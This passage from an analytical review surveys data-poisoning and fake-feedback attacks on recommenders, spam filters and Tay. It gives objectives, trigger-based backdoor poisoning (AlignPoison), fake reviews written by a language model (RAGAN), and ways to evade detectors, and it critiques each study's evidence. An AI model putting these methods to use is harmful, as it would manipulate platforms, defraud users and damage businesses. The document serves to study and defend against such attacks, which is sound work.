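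Linking the target to the most popular item is not the best strategy, because the other items on that item's page also tend to have many joint visits. In simulations with 100,000 items, Yang, Gong and Cai found that attackers who calculated where to place their fake visits did clearly better than those who simply started with the most popular items. Attackers who knew more about the system also did better, but one who could see only the public recommendation lists still achieved almost a third of what one with full knowledge achieved.

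The researchers also tested the attack on five live websites for three weeks, using a single computer. On YouTube, they promoted 20 randomly chosen videos. On average, each appeared in the recommendations beside more than 200 other videos, which together had more than 600,000 views. More than half of the attempted links worked, and the lists changed one to two days after the fake visits. On Yelp, the average target appeared beside more than 20 restaurants, although some recommendations never moved, perhaps because businesses had paid for them. On LinkedIn, the average target gained about 15 appearances. The attack was less successful on eBay, where view counts were not public. Results on Amazon were difficult to measure because the site replaced its view-based recommendations with purchase-based ones once an item sold more than a few copies.

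The researchers could also remove items from lists, but this took more fake visits because they had to promote several other items above the one they wanted to hide. They reported their findings to the companies.

These tests are the best evidence in this section because they changed what real services recommended. But they measured where the targets appeared, not whether people clicked on them, so they don't show whether real viewers would have maintained the false links after the fake visits stopped. The tests are also old. Google had by then described a more complex neural recommender for YouTube, and Yang, Gong and Cai did not know whether the attack would work against it.

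### PipAttack: disguising the target as a popular item

Some recommenders use federated learning, in which each user's device keeps its own data, works out how the shared model should change to fit that user, and sends only that update to a central server. The server averages the updates from many devices and sends back the new model. This protects privacy and hides most of the data from attackers. But an attacker who controls some of the devices can send any update, which influences the model much more directly than false ratings do.

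In *PipAttack*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack for this setting that exploits popularity bias. They noticed that as a recommender trains, the embeddings of popular items gather in one region and those of unpopular items in another. A small neural network could predict an item's popularity from its embedding with an F1 score above 0.8 (a perfect score is 1). If the attacker moves the target item's embedding into the popular region, the recommender treats the target much as it treats popular items.

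The attack looks for false updates that minimise the sum of three terms:

L = L(promotion) + α × L(popularity) + γ × L(distance)

The first term is small when the model gives the target a high score for every user the attacker controls. The second is small when the neural network classifies the target as one of the most popular items. The third is small when the false updates resemble ordinary ones, so that they attract less attention and do less damage to the model's accuracy. The weights α and γ scale the second and third terms.

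Zhang, Huang and colleagues simulated the attack on film data from MovieLens and phone-product data from Amazon. They targeted the least popular item in each dataset, since it should be the hardest to promote. The attacker controlled 10 to 40 per cent of the MovieLens users and 5 to 30 per cent of the Amazon users. Even with the smallest shares, every user had the target among their top five recommendations after the 40th round of training, and the other recommendations stayed about as accurate as before. Two methods of combining updates, both meant to resist malicious devices, did not prevent the attack.

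The researchers removed the second term, which disguises the target as popular, and repeated the attack with 20 per cent malicious users. The target still reached everyone, by the 17th round on the film data and the 14th on the phone data, but the full attack got there much sooner. Removing the first term, which promotes the target directly, severely weakened the attack. The attack therefore relied mainly on direct promotion, and exploiting popularity bias made it faster.

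The shares of malicious users are a serious limitation. They come to roughly 600 or 660 devices in these small datasets, but 5 per cent of daily users on a service the size of Kuaishou would be more than 20 million. Each device would also have to run altered software, so clicking from an ordinary account wouldn't be enough. The simulated attacker also knew each item's popularity, which the researchers calculated from the full dataset. A real attacker would have to estimate it from charts and sales figures.

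### IndirectAD: promotion through a second item

Mao and colleagues designed their attack, IndirectAD, to need fewer fake users. They note that earlier attacks typically needed to control at least 1 per cent of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a service with a million users. IndirectAD uses between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, or 500 to 1,000 accounts on the same service.

The attack promotes a target item by also promoting a second item, called the trigger, that the intended audience is more likely to accept. The attacker trains a stand-in recommender on part of the platform's data; some companies have published such data for research. They then use the stand-in to estimate which item would be easiest to promote, choose it as the trigger, and create fake profiles that contain both the trigger and the target. An optimisation method adjusts the rest of each profile. When the real recommender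 retrains, it learns that the two items share an audience, and the target gains some of the trigger's advantage.

Bestsellers work well as triggers, although the trigger need not be one. When Mao and colleagues searched only the 50 most popular books for triggers, the attack kept about 91 per cent of the effect it had when they searched all 20,679. The smaller search also saves the attacker most of the computing time.

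The attack was tested in simulation on four public datasets and three recommenders, by measuring the share of the intended audience who had the target among their top 20 recommendations. On Amazon book data, 10 fake users among about 22,000 raised this share from 0 to 1.14 per cent for one recommender, while an earlier attack with the same number of fake users had no effect. Five fake users raised it to 0.38 per cent. On datasets other than MovieLens, most results were below 1 per cent.

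These figures are easy to overinterpret. The percentages for the book data are all multiples of 1/1,050. If the intended audience had 1,050 members, the best result, 1.14 per cent, amounts to 12 people. That audience also had similar tastes, and when the researchers chose the audience at random, the result fell to 0.40 per cent. On MovieLens, a single fake user appeared to raise the share from 5.82 to 6.20 per cent, but two measurements without any attack differed by more than that, at 5.36 and 5.82 per cent. In what seems to be the same test on the book data, the earlier attack scores 0 in one comparison and 0.31 per cent in another.

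The study makes it plausible that a few accounts can have some effect. Using 10 accounts to reach 12 people, up from none, achieves little unless the platform keeps retraining and those 12 people's clicks bring in others. Mao and colleagues did not simulate that loop. They also say that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms, which have defences against bots and fraud that the simulation leaves out.

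### Probing a model to embarrass its owner

As the mortgage example showed, an attacker can also exploit bias without changing the model, by sending it matched applications from two groups and publishing the difference in refusal rates. If the lender's model refuses 60 of 200 applications from one group and 40 of 200 from the other, the gap of ten percentage points is a little over twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

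An honest auditor and an attacker may differ in what they publish. Suppose a model treats every group alike, and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one comparison falsely suggests discrimination is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An attacker who only wants a damaging headline can publish that comparison and leave out the rest.

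Continuous retraining makes such accusations harder to settle. By the time the owner investigates, the model may have changed several times, and the owner can repeat the test only if someone saved the old version. In a recommender, the prober's own clicks also affect what the system recommends next. A person could train an account to receive offensive recommendations, then publish screenshots as if they had appeared unprompted.

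The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. There is good evidence that models can treat groups differently, including the studies of job advertising that Chen and colleagues cite. There is also reason to think an accusation can hurt a company even if it is wrong. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times the credit limit it gave his wife. The complaint spread widely, and New York's financial regulator investigated the issuing bank, reporting in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Hansson was a customer with a grievance, so the case shows only that a malicious accuser could cause similar trouble. Sestito argues reasonably that people might do this deliberately, but doesn't measure how often they do or how much harm results.

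Roy and colleagues also mention the risk that adversaries could use biased recommendations to work out private facts about users. This would harm users more than the company's reputation, and the attacker would have to learn about particular people.

### Would less popularity bias help?

Reducing popularity bias should make a single push less valuable. In the two-item example, lowering a from 2 to 0.5 makes an advantage fade instead of grow. Mansoury and colleagues also expect algorithms that control popularity bias to slow its growth over repeated rounds, but they leave testing this to future work. If Barlacchi and colleagues' results for NeuMF hold outside their simulation, a company may be able to reduce the bias without losing accuracy. There is some reason for caution, because no algorithm was consistently the most accurate across both datasets in their 2026 study.

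It would help less against an attacker who keeps going. If fake accounts make the first item look 10 per cent better than the second in every round, the first item's share settles at about 54.8 per cent, even with a = 0.5, and stays there until the fake accounts stop. The system is supposed to reward quality, and it can't distinguish this false quality from real quality.

The PipAttack results also suggest that reducing popularity bias would have limited benefit, because the attack succeeded without its popularity term. This evidence is indirect, since Zhang, Huang and colleagues removed the attacker's use of the bias but left the bias in the recommender. An attack on a less biased model might turn out differently.

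Some corrections for popularity make other attacks easier. The clearest case is the co-visitation example, where dividing by the number of visitors stops popular items from dominating every list but also lets 50 fake profiles lift an item that hardly anyone has seen. The same problem could arise with any method that gives extra weight to rare items. When an item has ten real visitors, a handful of fake ones can make up a large part of the model's data on it, and the correction multiplies their influence. Such a change would make bandwagon attacks somewhat less effective but would help an attacker with an obscure product and a few accounts.

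A minimum number of visits, like the one YouTube used, closes part of this gap. Yang, Gong and Cai set the threshold at 500 visits in their simulations, so the target in the example above, with 60, would not qualify. Similarly, ByteDance's Monolith creates no embedding for items that appear only a few times. But fake visits can count towards the threshold, and a high threshold keeps legitimate new items off the lists for longer, which gives their sellers a reason to buy fake visits too.

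## How fake profiles put a new bias into a recommender

An attacker can also promote an item by giving the recommender a new bias instead of exploiting one it already has. If the model learns from ratings, false ratings can make it score one item too high for most users, which is bias in the sense of statistical error. This is difficult with a limited number of accounts, and researchers have framed the choice of what those accounts should rate as a mathematical problem. They ran the attacks described below only in simulation, on stored data, unlike the co-visitation attacks, which ran on live websites.

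### The attacker's problem

The attacker submits fake profiles, the operator trains the model on real and fake data together, and only then does it become clear whether the profiles worked. The problem therefore consists of one optimisation inside another. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, a survey of 45 papers, write it in a general form. For an attacker who wants to promote a single item, it becomes:

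F* = the F that maximises h(t, Θ*(F))

Θ*(F) = the Θ that minimises L(Θ, D ∪ F)

Here D is the real users' data and F is the set of fake profiles, so the operator trains on D ∪ F. Θ stands for the model's parameters, L for its training error, and Θ*(F) for the model trained with the fake profiles included. The hit ratio h is the share of real users whose top N recommendations include the target item t. The attacker can create at most m profiles, and each may rate the target and at most n other items. These "filler items" make the profile look ordinary and connect it to real users with similar tastes.

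Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, point out that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. In one of their tests, each fake user picks 20 filler items from the 25,229 in a Yelp dataset. There are more than 10⁶⁹ possible selections, even before choosing scores, and the attacker would have to retrain the whole recommender to evaluate one exactly. Trial and error also gives little guidance, because a slightly better fake rating usually leaves every top-10 list unchanged. The hit ratio then doesn't show that the change was in the right direction.

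Their solution is for matrix factorisation, a common method that represents each user and each item by a list of numbers, or vector, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two vectors. They build the fake profiles one at a time, allow fractional ratings during the calculation, and replace the hit ratio with a smooth penalty. For each item on a real user's list, the penalty is

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/b))

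where d is the predicted rating of that item minus the predicted rating of the target, and b sets how sharply the penalty changes. They use b = 0.01. If the target trails the item by 0.02 stars, the penalty is 0.88, and if it leads by 0.02 stars, the penalty is 0.12. Small improvements now count, so the attacker can calculate which way to adjust each fake rating.

To avoid retraining, the attacker estimates how a small change in a fake rating would move the item vectors, holding the real users' vectors fixed. The attacker uses this calculation only to choose the filler items, then draws their scores at random around each item's average rating, because the calculated scores might look odd.

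The influence function in the paper's title answers a related question: how much would a prediction change if one rating disappeared from the training data? The answer is approximately

change ≈ (1 / number of ratings) × ∇r̂ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The last term, ∇ℓ, describes how the error on that rating depends on the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, which shows how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. The first term, ∇r̂, describes how the prediction depends on the parameters. The attacker computes all three from a model they have trained once. Fang, Gong and Liu use the formula to find the 400 real users who matter most for the target item, then optimise the fake profiles for those users alone.

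This helped on a dataset of Amazon music ratings. With fake users equal to 0.5 per cent of the real ones, the hit ratio reached 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent when the attack optimised for everyone and 9.4 per cent when it used 400 random users. On Yelp, optimising for everyone did slightly better.

An outsider without the operator's model can optimise the profiles against a substitute, as IndirectAD does, and hope they also work on the real system. Other attackers in Wang and colleagues' survey query the real recommender and train the substitute to imitate its recommendations, or start with user data from another platform.

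### From hand-made profiles to generated ones

The earliest fake profiles followed simple rules. In a random attack, each fake user gives the target item the top score and rates a random selection of other items with scores that match the site-wide average. An average attack draws each of those other scores from that item's usual range, so the fake user agrees with more real people.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, compared these rules with optimised profiles. Their recommender treats ratings as links between users and items, takes a random walk along the links from each user, and recommends the unrated items where the walk spends most time. On MovieLens data from 943 people, with 3 per cent fake users, the two rules raised the target's hit ratio from 0.22 per cent (about 2 people) to 0.38 per cent (about 4), and optimised profiles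 raised it to 1.34 per cent (about 13). On Amazon video ratings, from a similar starting point, random profiles raised it to 14.6 per cent and optimised ones to 18.3 per cent.

The amount of data per user seems to have mattered more than the sophistication of the attack. The MovieLens users had rated about 106 films each, and the Amazon users fewer than 10 videos. Fang, Gong and colleagues suspect that sparse data make it easier for a fake user to resemble many real ones. Their headline result, in which an unpopular item was recommended to 580 times more people, also comes from the Amazon data. The item's initial hit ratio was 0.01 per cent, less than one person on average, and random profiles alone increased it 317-fold.

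The 2020 attack on matrix factorisation gave a more substantial result. On Yelp data from 11,534 people, about 58 fake users raised the average target's hit ratio from 0.15 to 22.6 per cent, or from about 17 people to 2,600. When a detector first removed the accounts it flagged, the hit ratio fell to 4.7 per cent. That detector was trained on 800 labelled examples of the same attack, more help than an operator would normally have.

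In *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other, to create fake profiles. The generator takes part of a real user's profile and adds ratings for a few chosen items. The discriminator learns to distinguish the results from genuine profiles, while the generator learns to produce profiles that the discriminator classifies as genuine. Each fake profile therefore reflects some real person's tastes, including unusual ones.

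They added 50 fake users, about 5 per cent, to the same 943-person MovieLens dataset. Against one standard recommender, the target reached 18.5 per cent of users, hardly more than the 17.9 per cent with the old average attack. Against a neural recommender, the gap was wider, at 17.0 per cent to 11.1 per cent. These are hit ratios after the attack, and there is no figure for before it. The method's main advantage was that its profiles were much harder for the study's detectors to pick out.

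### Reviews written by a language model

On a site with written reviews, an account that leaves only stars gives little reason for its opinions, and some recommenders now learn from the text as well. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, therefore gave each fake rating a matching review. An earlier version of their attack used GPT-2, a 2019 language model that often repeated itself or got the product wrong. The new version, RAGAN, uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash without additional training. The attack shows the model real reviews of similar products and asks it to write from varied points of view, so that the accounts don't all sound alike.

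The rest of the system resembles the attack by Lin and colleagues but adds a substitute recommender, which scores how well the profiles promote the target. A detector scores how real the profiles look, and the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

The strongest results are against DeepCoNN, a recommender that uses the text of reviews. Without an attack, the target item appeared in nobody's top 10. In a dataset of 1,429 people who had reviewed musical instruments on Amazon, seven fake users (0.5 per cent of the population) put it in the top 10 for 33.2 per cent of users, compared with 12.2 per cent for the GPT-2 version of the attack. The average product in this dataset has about 11 reviews, so seven enthusiastic ones are a large addition. On Yelp data, with about 23 reviews per item, eight fake users put the target in the top 10 for 8.4 per cent of users.

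Better text accounts for part of the gain. With 3 per cent fake users, the hit ratio on the instrument data was 56.2 per cent. When the researchers removed the example reviews from the prompt, it fell to 40.6 per cent, about the same as with the GPT-2 version. The example reviews helped even against a recommender that uses only ratings, where the hit ratio was 63.1 per cent with them and 55.8 per cent without. The benefit there must be indirect, perhaps because richer reviews make the substitute a better guide to which ratings to fake.

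The evidence that RAGAN's profiles escape notice is weaker. Yang, Li and colleagues plotted real and fake profiles using their own detector's internal representation, and the two overlapped, but the attack had been trained against that detector. They also took the reviews' low perplexity, meaning that another language model could easily predict the wording, as a sign of natural writing. But machine-written text also tends to be predictable, and some programs use that to detect it. They did not ask human readers whether the reviews seemed genuine or whether they would have bought the product.

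### Reaching some users and avoiding others

Promoting an item to everyone is wasteful and conspicuous if only some people are likely to want it. Lin and colleagues had already found that their fake profiles could have more effect on a chosen audience. On the MovieLens data, the target film reached 25.4 per cent of users who liked certain competing films, compared with 18.5 per cent of all users.

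*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of promoting an item to one group while keeping it away from everyone else. In its example, a seller of dietary supplements wants to reach older people without younger users noticing. The attacker can't see anyone's age, so the target group is people who have interacted with items that suggest old age, such as medicines and walking sticks.

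The setting is federated learning, as in PipAttack, so the malicious users send false model updates instead of false ratings. Each malicious device invents two kinds of user, one with the revealing items in its history and one with random items. It then looks for an update that minimises

L = −log r̂(target group, t) − log(1 − r̂(others, t))

where r̂ is the predicted chance that a user of each kind will want the target item t. The first term pulls the item towards the chosen group and the second pushes it away from everyone else. In this basic form the attack reached nobody, because the two groups share many tastes and the terms worked against each other. The full version pushes the invented groups further apart, adds more items like the revealing ones, makes the target resemble those items, and shifts effort during training towards whichever group is going badly.

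On MovieLens data from 6,040 people, six malicious devices put the target in the top five recommendations of everyone in the chosen group and 3.8 per cent of everyone else. PipAttack, also with six devices, put the target in everyone's top five. Zhang, Huang and colleagues had tested PipAttack on MovieLens with at least 10 per cent malicious users, but it can evidently work with far fewer. PipAttack reached no one in a dataset of computer games, though.

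The separation between groups looks weaker in numbers of people than in percentages. The published figures are consistent with a chosen group of 7 people in a smaller MovieLens dataset and 61 in the games dataset. If those sizes are right, the attack put the item in the top five for everyone in both groups, but also for about 59 people outside the group in MovieLens and 232 in the games dataset. With lists of ten games, it reached more than 2,000 outsiders. A supplement seller might accept that spillover, but the attack would not be very discreet.

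Like PipAttack, the attack needs altered devices, but targeting a chosen group doesn't depend on federated learning. In their survey, Wang and colleagues mention an earlier attack, from 2023, that targets a group using ordinary fake profiles that copy how its members behave.

### AlignPoison: teaching a recommender what comes next

Generative recommenders can be attacked in a different way. They read a user's history in order and predict the next item by producing its codes one by one. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a few fake histories could teach such a model that one item follows another.

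Each fake history ends with a popular item (the trigger) followed by an obscure one (the target). After training, the model should recommend the target to people who have just viewed the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack is a kind of backdoor, except that ordinary shoppers activate it unknowingly. In one example, the attack made a metal hose clamp the model's top recommendation for someone who had just viewed a digital caliper. The clamp had not been among the model's top 50 recommendations before the attack.

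The researchers also chose which items to put before the trigger. They reasoned that the share of real histories in which a context Q comes just before the trigger is

share of histories containing Q × chance that the trigger follows Q

An outside attacker doesn't know how common a context Q is or how often the trigger follows it, so they estimate both from the recommender's output. Items that the recommender suggests often are probably common, and if it ranks the trigger highly after Q, the trigger probably tends to follow Q. The attacker spreads the fake histories over the contexts that score well on both estimates.

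The table gives the percentage-point increase in how often the target appeared in the top 10 for histories that end with the trigger. Two of the datasets come from Amazon and the third from a short-video service.

| Dataset | Fake histories | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, target | Chosen items, trigger, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
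| Industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

In most rows, the trigger adds more to the attack's effect than the choice of context does. Placing a popular item just before the target requires no queries and little skill, and on the office data at the 1 per cent level it worked as well as the full method. Choosing the context carefully helps most when the attacker has few fake histories, though on the video data it helps at both levels.

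Filling the context with popular items, as in a bandwagon attack, was usually less effective than filling it with random ones. On the office data at 1 per cent, the increase was 5.0 points instead of 33.5. This may be because random contexts train the model to predict the target after the trigger regardless of the earlier items, whereas a few repeated bestsellers tie that prediction to particular histories. Some of the differences may also be noise, since doubling the number of fake histories sometimes reduced the effect and the published settings give a single random seed for training.

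The percentages apply only to people who have just viewed the trigger. If one user in fifty has done so, a 52-point increase affects about one user in a hundred. That may still be enough for a seller who wants to reach a rival product's buyers, and the small reach also helps hide the attack, because overall accuracy hardly changes. A fraud detector from 2015, set to flag 1 per cent of real users, caught at most 1.2 per cent of the fake ones, which is little better than flagging accounts at random.

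### Poisoning that aims at unfair treatment

An attacker might want a model to treat a group of people worse, whatever happens to any particular item. The first experiments on this kind of bias, unfairness, used classifiers. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo used the same nested optimisation, but the attacker's goal was to widen the gap in outcomes between two groups. They tested the attack on artificial data and on COMPAS, a dataset researchers use to predict whether American defendants will reoffend. The added examples widened the gap both when the attacker knew the model and when the attacker had only a substitute for it.

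Mehrabi and colleagues followed with two more methods in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2021). One places false examples near selected people in the data to shift the model's decisions around them. The other uses influence calculations to strengthen the statistical link between a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and the model's decision. They tested both methods on COMPAS and on credit and drug-use records.

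These results do not carry over directly to recommenders. In a credit dataset, sex may be a column that the attacker can fill in, but on a shopping site the model may have only a user's clicks, so the attacker would have to imitate the group's behaviour, as in the subgroup attacks. The damage would also be different, because a person could get worse recommendations without being refused anything.

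Most attacks on recommenders have had aims other than unequal treatment. Wang and colleagues sort the aims into degrading the whole system, promoting or demoting particular items, and combinations of the two, with no category for unequal treatment. Among the newer attacks, Spattack comes closest, since it is designed to show one group something that it withholds from others. But Yan and colleagues measured exposure to the target and accuracy across all users. On the larger MovieLens dataset, accuracy barely changed, from 7.83 to 7.85 per cent, and an average over 6,040 people could easily hide worse recommendations for a small group. The mechanism is plausible for recommenders, but the direct evidence for it comes from classifiers.

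### What remains under more realistic conditions

Many of the earlier attacks were designed for an attacker who can see every user's ratings. This is partly realistic for Amazon or Yelp, where reviews are public, but much less so for a video service that keeps its logs private. Seeing less of the data seems to weaken an attack surprisingly little. When Yang, Li and colleagues let their attacker see only half the data, the hit ratio against DeepCoNN fell from 56.2 to 52.1 per cent on the instrument data and from 26.0 to 23.8 per cent on Yelp.

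AlignPoison assumes a less informed attacker, who sees no real histories and knows nothing about the model's parameters but can submit any history to the recommender and read the answer. On the video data, the attack achieved an increase of 22.5 points with 100 queries, compared with 23.2 with unlimited queries. Zhang, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depends on being able to submit any history, which few shopping sites allow. The attacker would normally have to act out the invented history with an account, which takes time and leaves traces.

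The size of the datasets is a more serious limitation, and the newer papers don't remove it. Even 0.1 per cent of Kuaishou's daily users would be 400,000 accounts. An attacker may need far fewer if the effect depends on the number of fake reviews relative to the target item's real reviews. RAGAN had a strong effect where products have 11 reviews and a weaker one where they have 23, which fits that explanation. It also fits the one Fang, Gong and colleagues suspected in 2018, that denser data protects everyone. A test that kept the number of fake accounts fixed while the platform grew would help separate the two explanations.

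These studies also cover only a short period. The researchers add the fake data, train the model and count how often the target appears. In Spattack the malicious devices can keep sending updates during training, but the real users' data never change. Wang and colleagues warn that the effect may become diluted as a recommender gathers more data. If the number of real users in the Yelp test grew by two thirds and the number of fake ones stayed at 58, the fake share would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent. That could cut the hit ratio from 22.6 to 6.4 per cent, the figures Fang, Gong and Liu measured at those two shares.

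Real users' clicks could instead prolong the target's advantage, as in the shopping-site example. None of these studies simulates those clicks, so results from a single retraining could overstate or understate how long the new bias lasts.

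## How false labels and ratings bias filters and chatbots

An attacker with fake profiles has to influence a recommender through made-up preferences. Many spam filters and chatbots offer a more direct route, because their operators ask users to judge the output. A user who presses "not spam" under an email, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, labels an example. If the operator trains on that label, the user's judgement affects the next model. The operator can see which account submitted the label but not whether the user meant it.

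An attacker can also write a message that teaches a filter something wrong even if everyone labels it correctly, as experiments on the filters SpamBayes and DeepQuarantine show.

### Getting bad content accepted, or good content punished

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on anti-abuse work at Google, distinguishes two aims. In model skewing, in the narrower sense introduced earlier, attackers try to get their own content accepted, as when a spammer marks spam as "not spam". In feedback weaponization, attackers use reports or ratings to make a system treat someone else's legitimate content as abusive. For example, a shop might report a rival's newsletter as spam.

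In 2017 users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores, hoping to lower its ranking. Bursztein presents this as feedback weaponization, but doesn't report whether the ranking fell or whether either store trained a model on the ratings. Other attackers weaponize feedback to take revenge or damage a competitor. Google has also seen attackers add fake likes to legitimate content so that Google would penalise the owner.

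An attack that makes a filter block genuine mail can also let spam through, because users will switch the filter off if it blocks too many genuine messages.

### The attempts on Gmail

According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

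A spammer could bias a simple filter by falsely reporting spam as "not spam". Suppose users have judged 10,000 messages containing a certain phrase and called 9,500 of them spam, which makes the phrase strong evidence of spam. If the spammer's accounts add 10,000 false "not spam" reports on similar messages, the share labelled spam falls from 95 to 47.5 per cent, and the phrase becomes almost useless to the filter. The spammer presumably needs many accounts that receive the spam, since people normally judge only their own mail.

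Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports or accounts the spammers used, or whether any of the attempts changed the filter or put more spam in people's inboxes. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one classifier might have achieved little. The spammers may have persisted because the method worked, or equally because trying took little effort. The case is good evidence that people attempt model skewing on a live system, but very little evidence of how well it works.

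### SpamBayes: correct labels on misleading mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) measured the effect of an attack, though they used stored mail. Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its members receive. They also assumed that the attacker can only send email and that the organisation correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam.

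SpamBayes gives each word w a score:

score(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and h is the share of good messages that contain it. A score near 0 suggests good mail and a score near 1 suggests spam. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of a message's most telling words into a single number between 0 and 1. By default it accepts messages that score 0.15 or less, treats those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest "unsure".

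In what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, each message contains tens of thousands of words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter treats all of those words as stronger signs of spam. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain every word in this table. The scores leave out the adjustment for rare words.

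| Word | Good messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project's name | 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| "Invoice" | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| "Meeting" | 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The attack does its damage by changing how the filter scores less common words, such as the names of projects and colleagues, which would otherwise be the filter's best evidence that a message is genuine. The scores of common words hardly change.

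SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of good mail when 101 of the roughly 10,000 messages in its training set, or 1 per cent, were attack messages. Nelson and colleagues judged that most people would gain nothing from using the filter at that error rate. The attack messages contained 90,000 words common in Usenet discussion groups. Messages built from a standard English dictionary did less damage, even with more words, because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

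The attack added far more text than the figure of 1 per cent suggests. At 2 per cent of messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail. At 1 per cent it would still have contained about three times as much, and an administrator who checked message lengths would almost certainly have noticed it.

A second version, the focused attack, needs less text because it aims at one expected message. A contractor who wants a competitor's bid to disappear could send the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 good messages as targets and, for each, added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker had guessed 30 per cent of the target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60 per cent of the targets. The words the attacker missed became slightly less suspicious, because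 the total amount of spam had grown while their own counts had not, but this change was too small to offset the effect of the guessed words. The focused attack has the same purpose as feedback weaponization but involves no false feedback.

### DeepQuarantine: when another program supplies the label

False labels can bias a filter even when none of its labels come from buttons that users click. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, describes tests of DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails while the rest of the filter catches up with new spam. The network uses only technical headers: their order, the message's identifier and the name of the program that sent it. Its training labels are the verdicts of Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine.

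The imagined attacker wants Kaspersky's customers to stop receiving a rival company's mail. The attacker sends them messages with headers like the rival's and blatant spam in the body. The engine correctly labels the messages as spam. DeepQuarantine doesn't process the body, so it learns that headers like the rival's indicate spam. Kaspersky calls this model skewing, although the attacker's aim is to get legitimate mail blocked.

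Kaspersky's team simulated the attack by adding false examples to stored data. The article gives their shares as 0.1, 1.5 and 10 per cent, but later discusses results at 1 and 5 per cent, so "1.5" is probably a misprint for "1, 5". At about 5 per cent, the model tended strongly to quarantine the rival's real mail. To reach that share in a training set of 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send 5 million, and the team expected that monitoring would probably detect this.

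The attack needed far fewer messages when the team added a timestamp matching the day of the new model's release to the false headers, because this gave the model a simple pattern to learn. Now 0.1 per cent, or 100,000 messages in the same example, was enough to make the model treat the rival's mail as suspicious. At 1 per cent, the model relied mostly on the timestamp, so it also quarantined more mail from other companies whose message identifiers began with a timestamp.

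Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision or recall, the usual measures of how accurately it finds spam. The team had put the same share of false examples in the test data, also labelled as spam, so a model that marked mail with the rival's headers as spam was scored as correct on those examples. The rival's genuine mail would usually be too small a part of the total to affect the average.

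In a third test, the team set the timestamps a year ahead, since a real attacker is unlikely to know the release date. No test before release revealed the poisoning. But the model must still have the hidden pattern when that date arrives, and Kaspersky would presumably retrain it several times in a year. If the old examples had left the training set by then, the model might have lost the pattern.

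### Whether Tay learned or only repeated

Text that users type to a chatbot can become training data. The usual example is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter and other services on 23 March 2016 and took offline that evening after it posted many racist and otherwise offensive messages.

MITRE ATLAS still records Tay as a case of training-data poisoning. In its account, users coordinated to feed Tay offensive language, using a "repeat after me" command, and Tay then began to use such language unprompted with innocent users. The NIST taxonomy also treats Tay as a model that learned from harmful examples after its release.

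The public evidence that trolls poisoned the chatbot Tay is weak. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, reconstructed the day of the attack from tweets and 4chan posts. Trolls had been baiting Tay for hours, with little effect, when one discovered the "repeat after me" command at about 16:50. Five minutes later, another posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger at first called the result poisoning, but withdrew that claim the same day after finding no sign that Tay had reused the inserted text. Tay seemed to have repeated each sentence once, and the trolls had spread the screenshots.

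Tay made some of its odder remarks without being asked to repeat anything, according to The Verge's report from the time, which the AI Incident Database has preserved. Those remarks may not have come from the trolls either. In the post *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity argues that the data Microsoft used before the release were already toxic. He shows a seemingly witty reply that duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and suggests that many of the most notorious replies had similar origins. Tay also sent more than 96,000 tweets in a day, so even a rare kind of offensive reply was bound to appear.

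Neither blogger had seen Tay's code, and Merity was guessing at how it worked. To settle the question, someone would have to check whether Tay's unprompted replies came to resemble the trolls' messages in ways that its original data could not explain. Until Microsoft publishes the records needed to check this, simple repetition remains the better explanation for most of the worst posts, and Tay is a poor example of a poisoned model.

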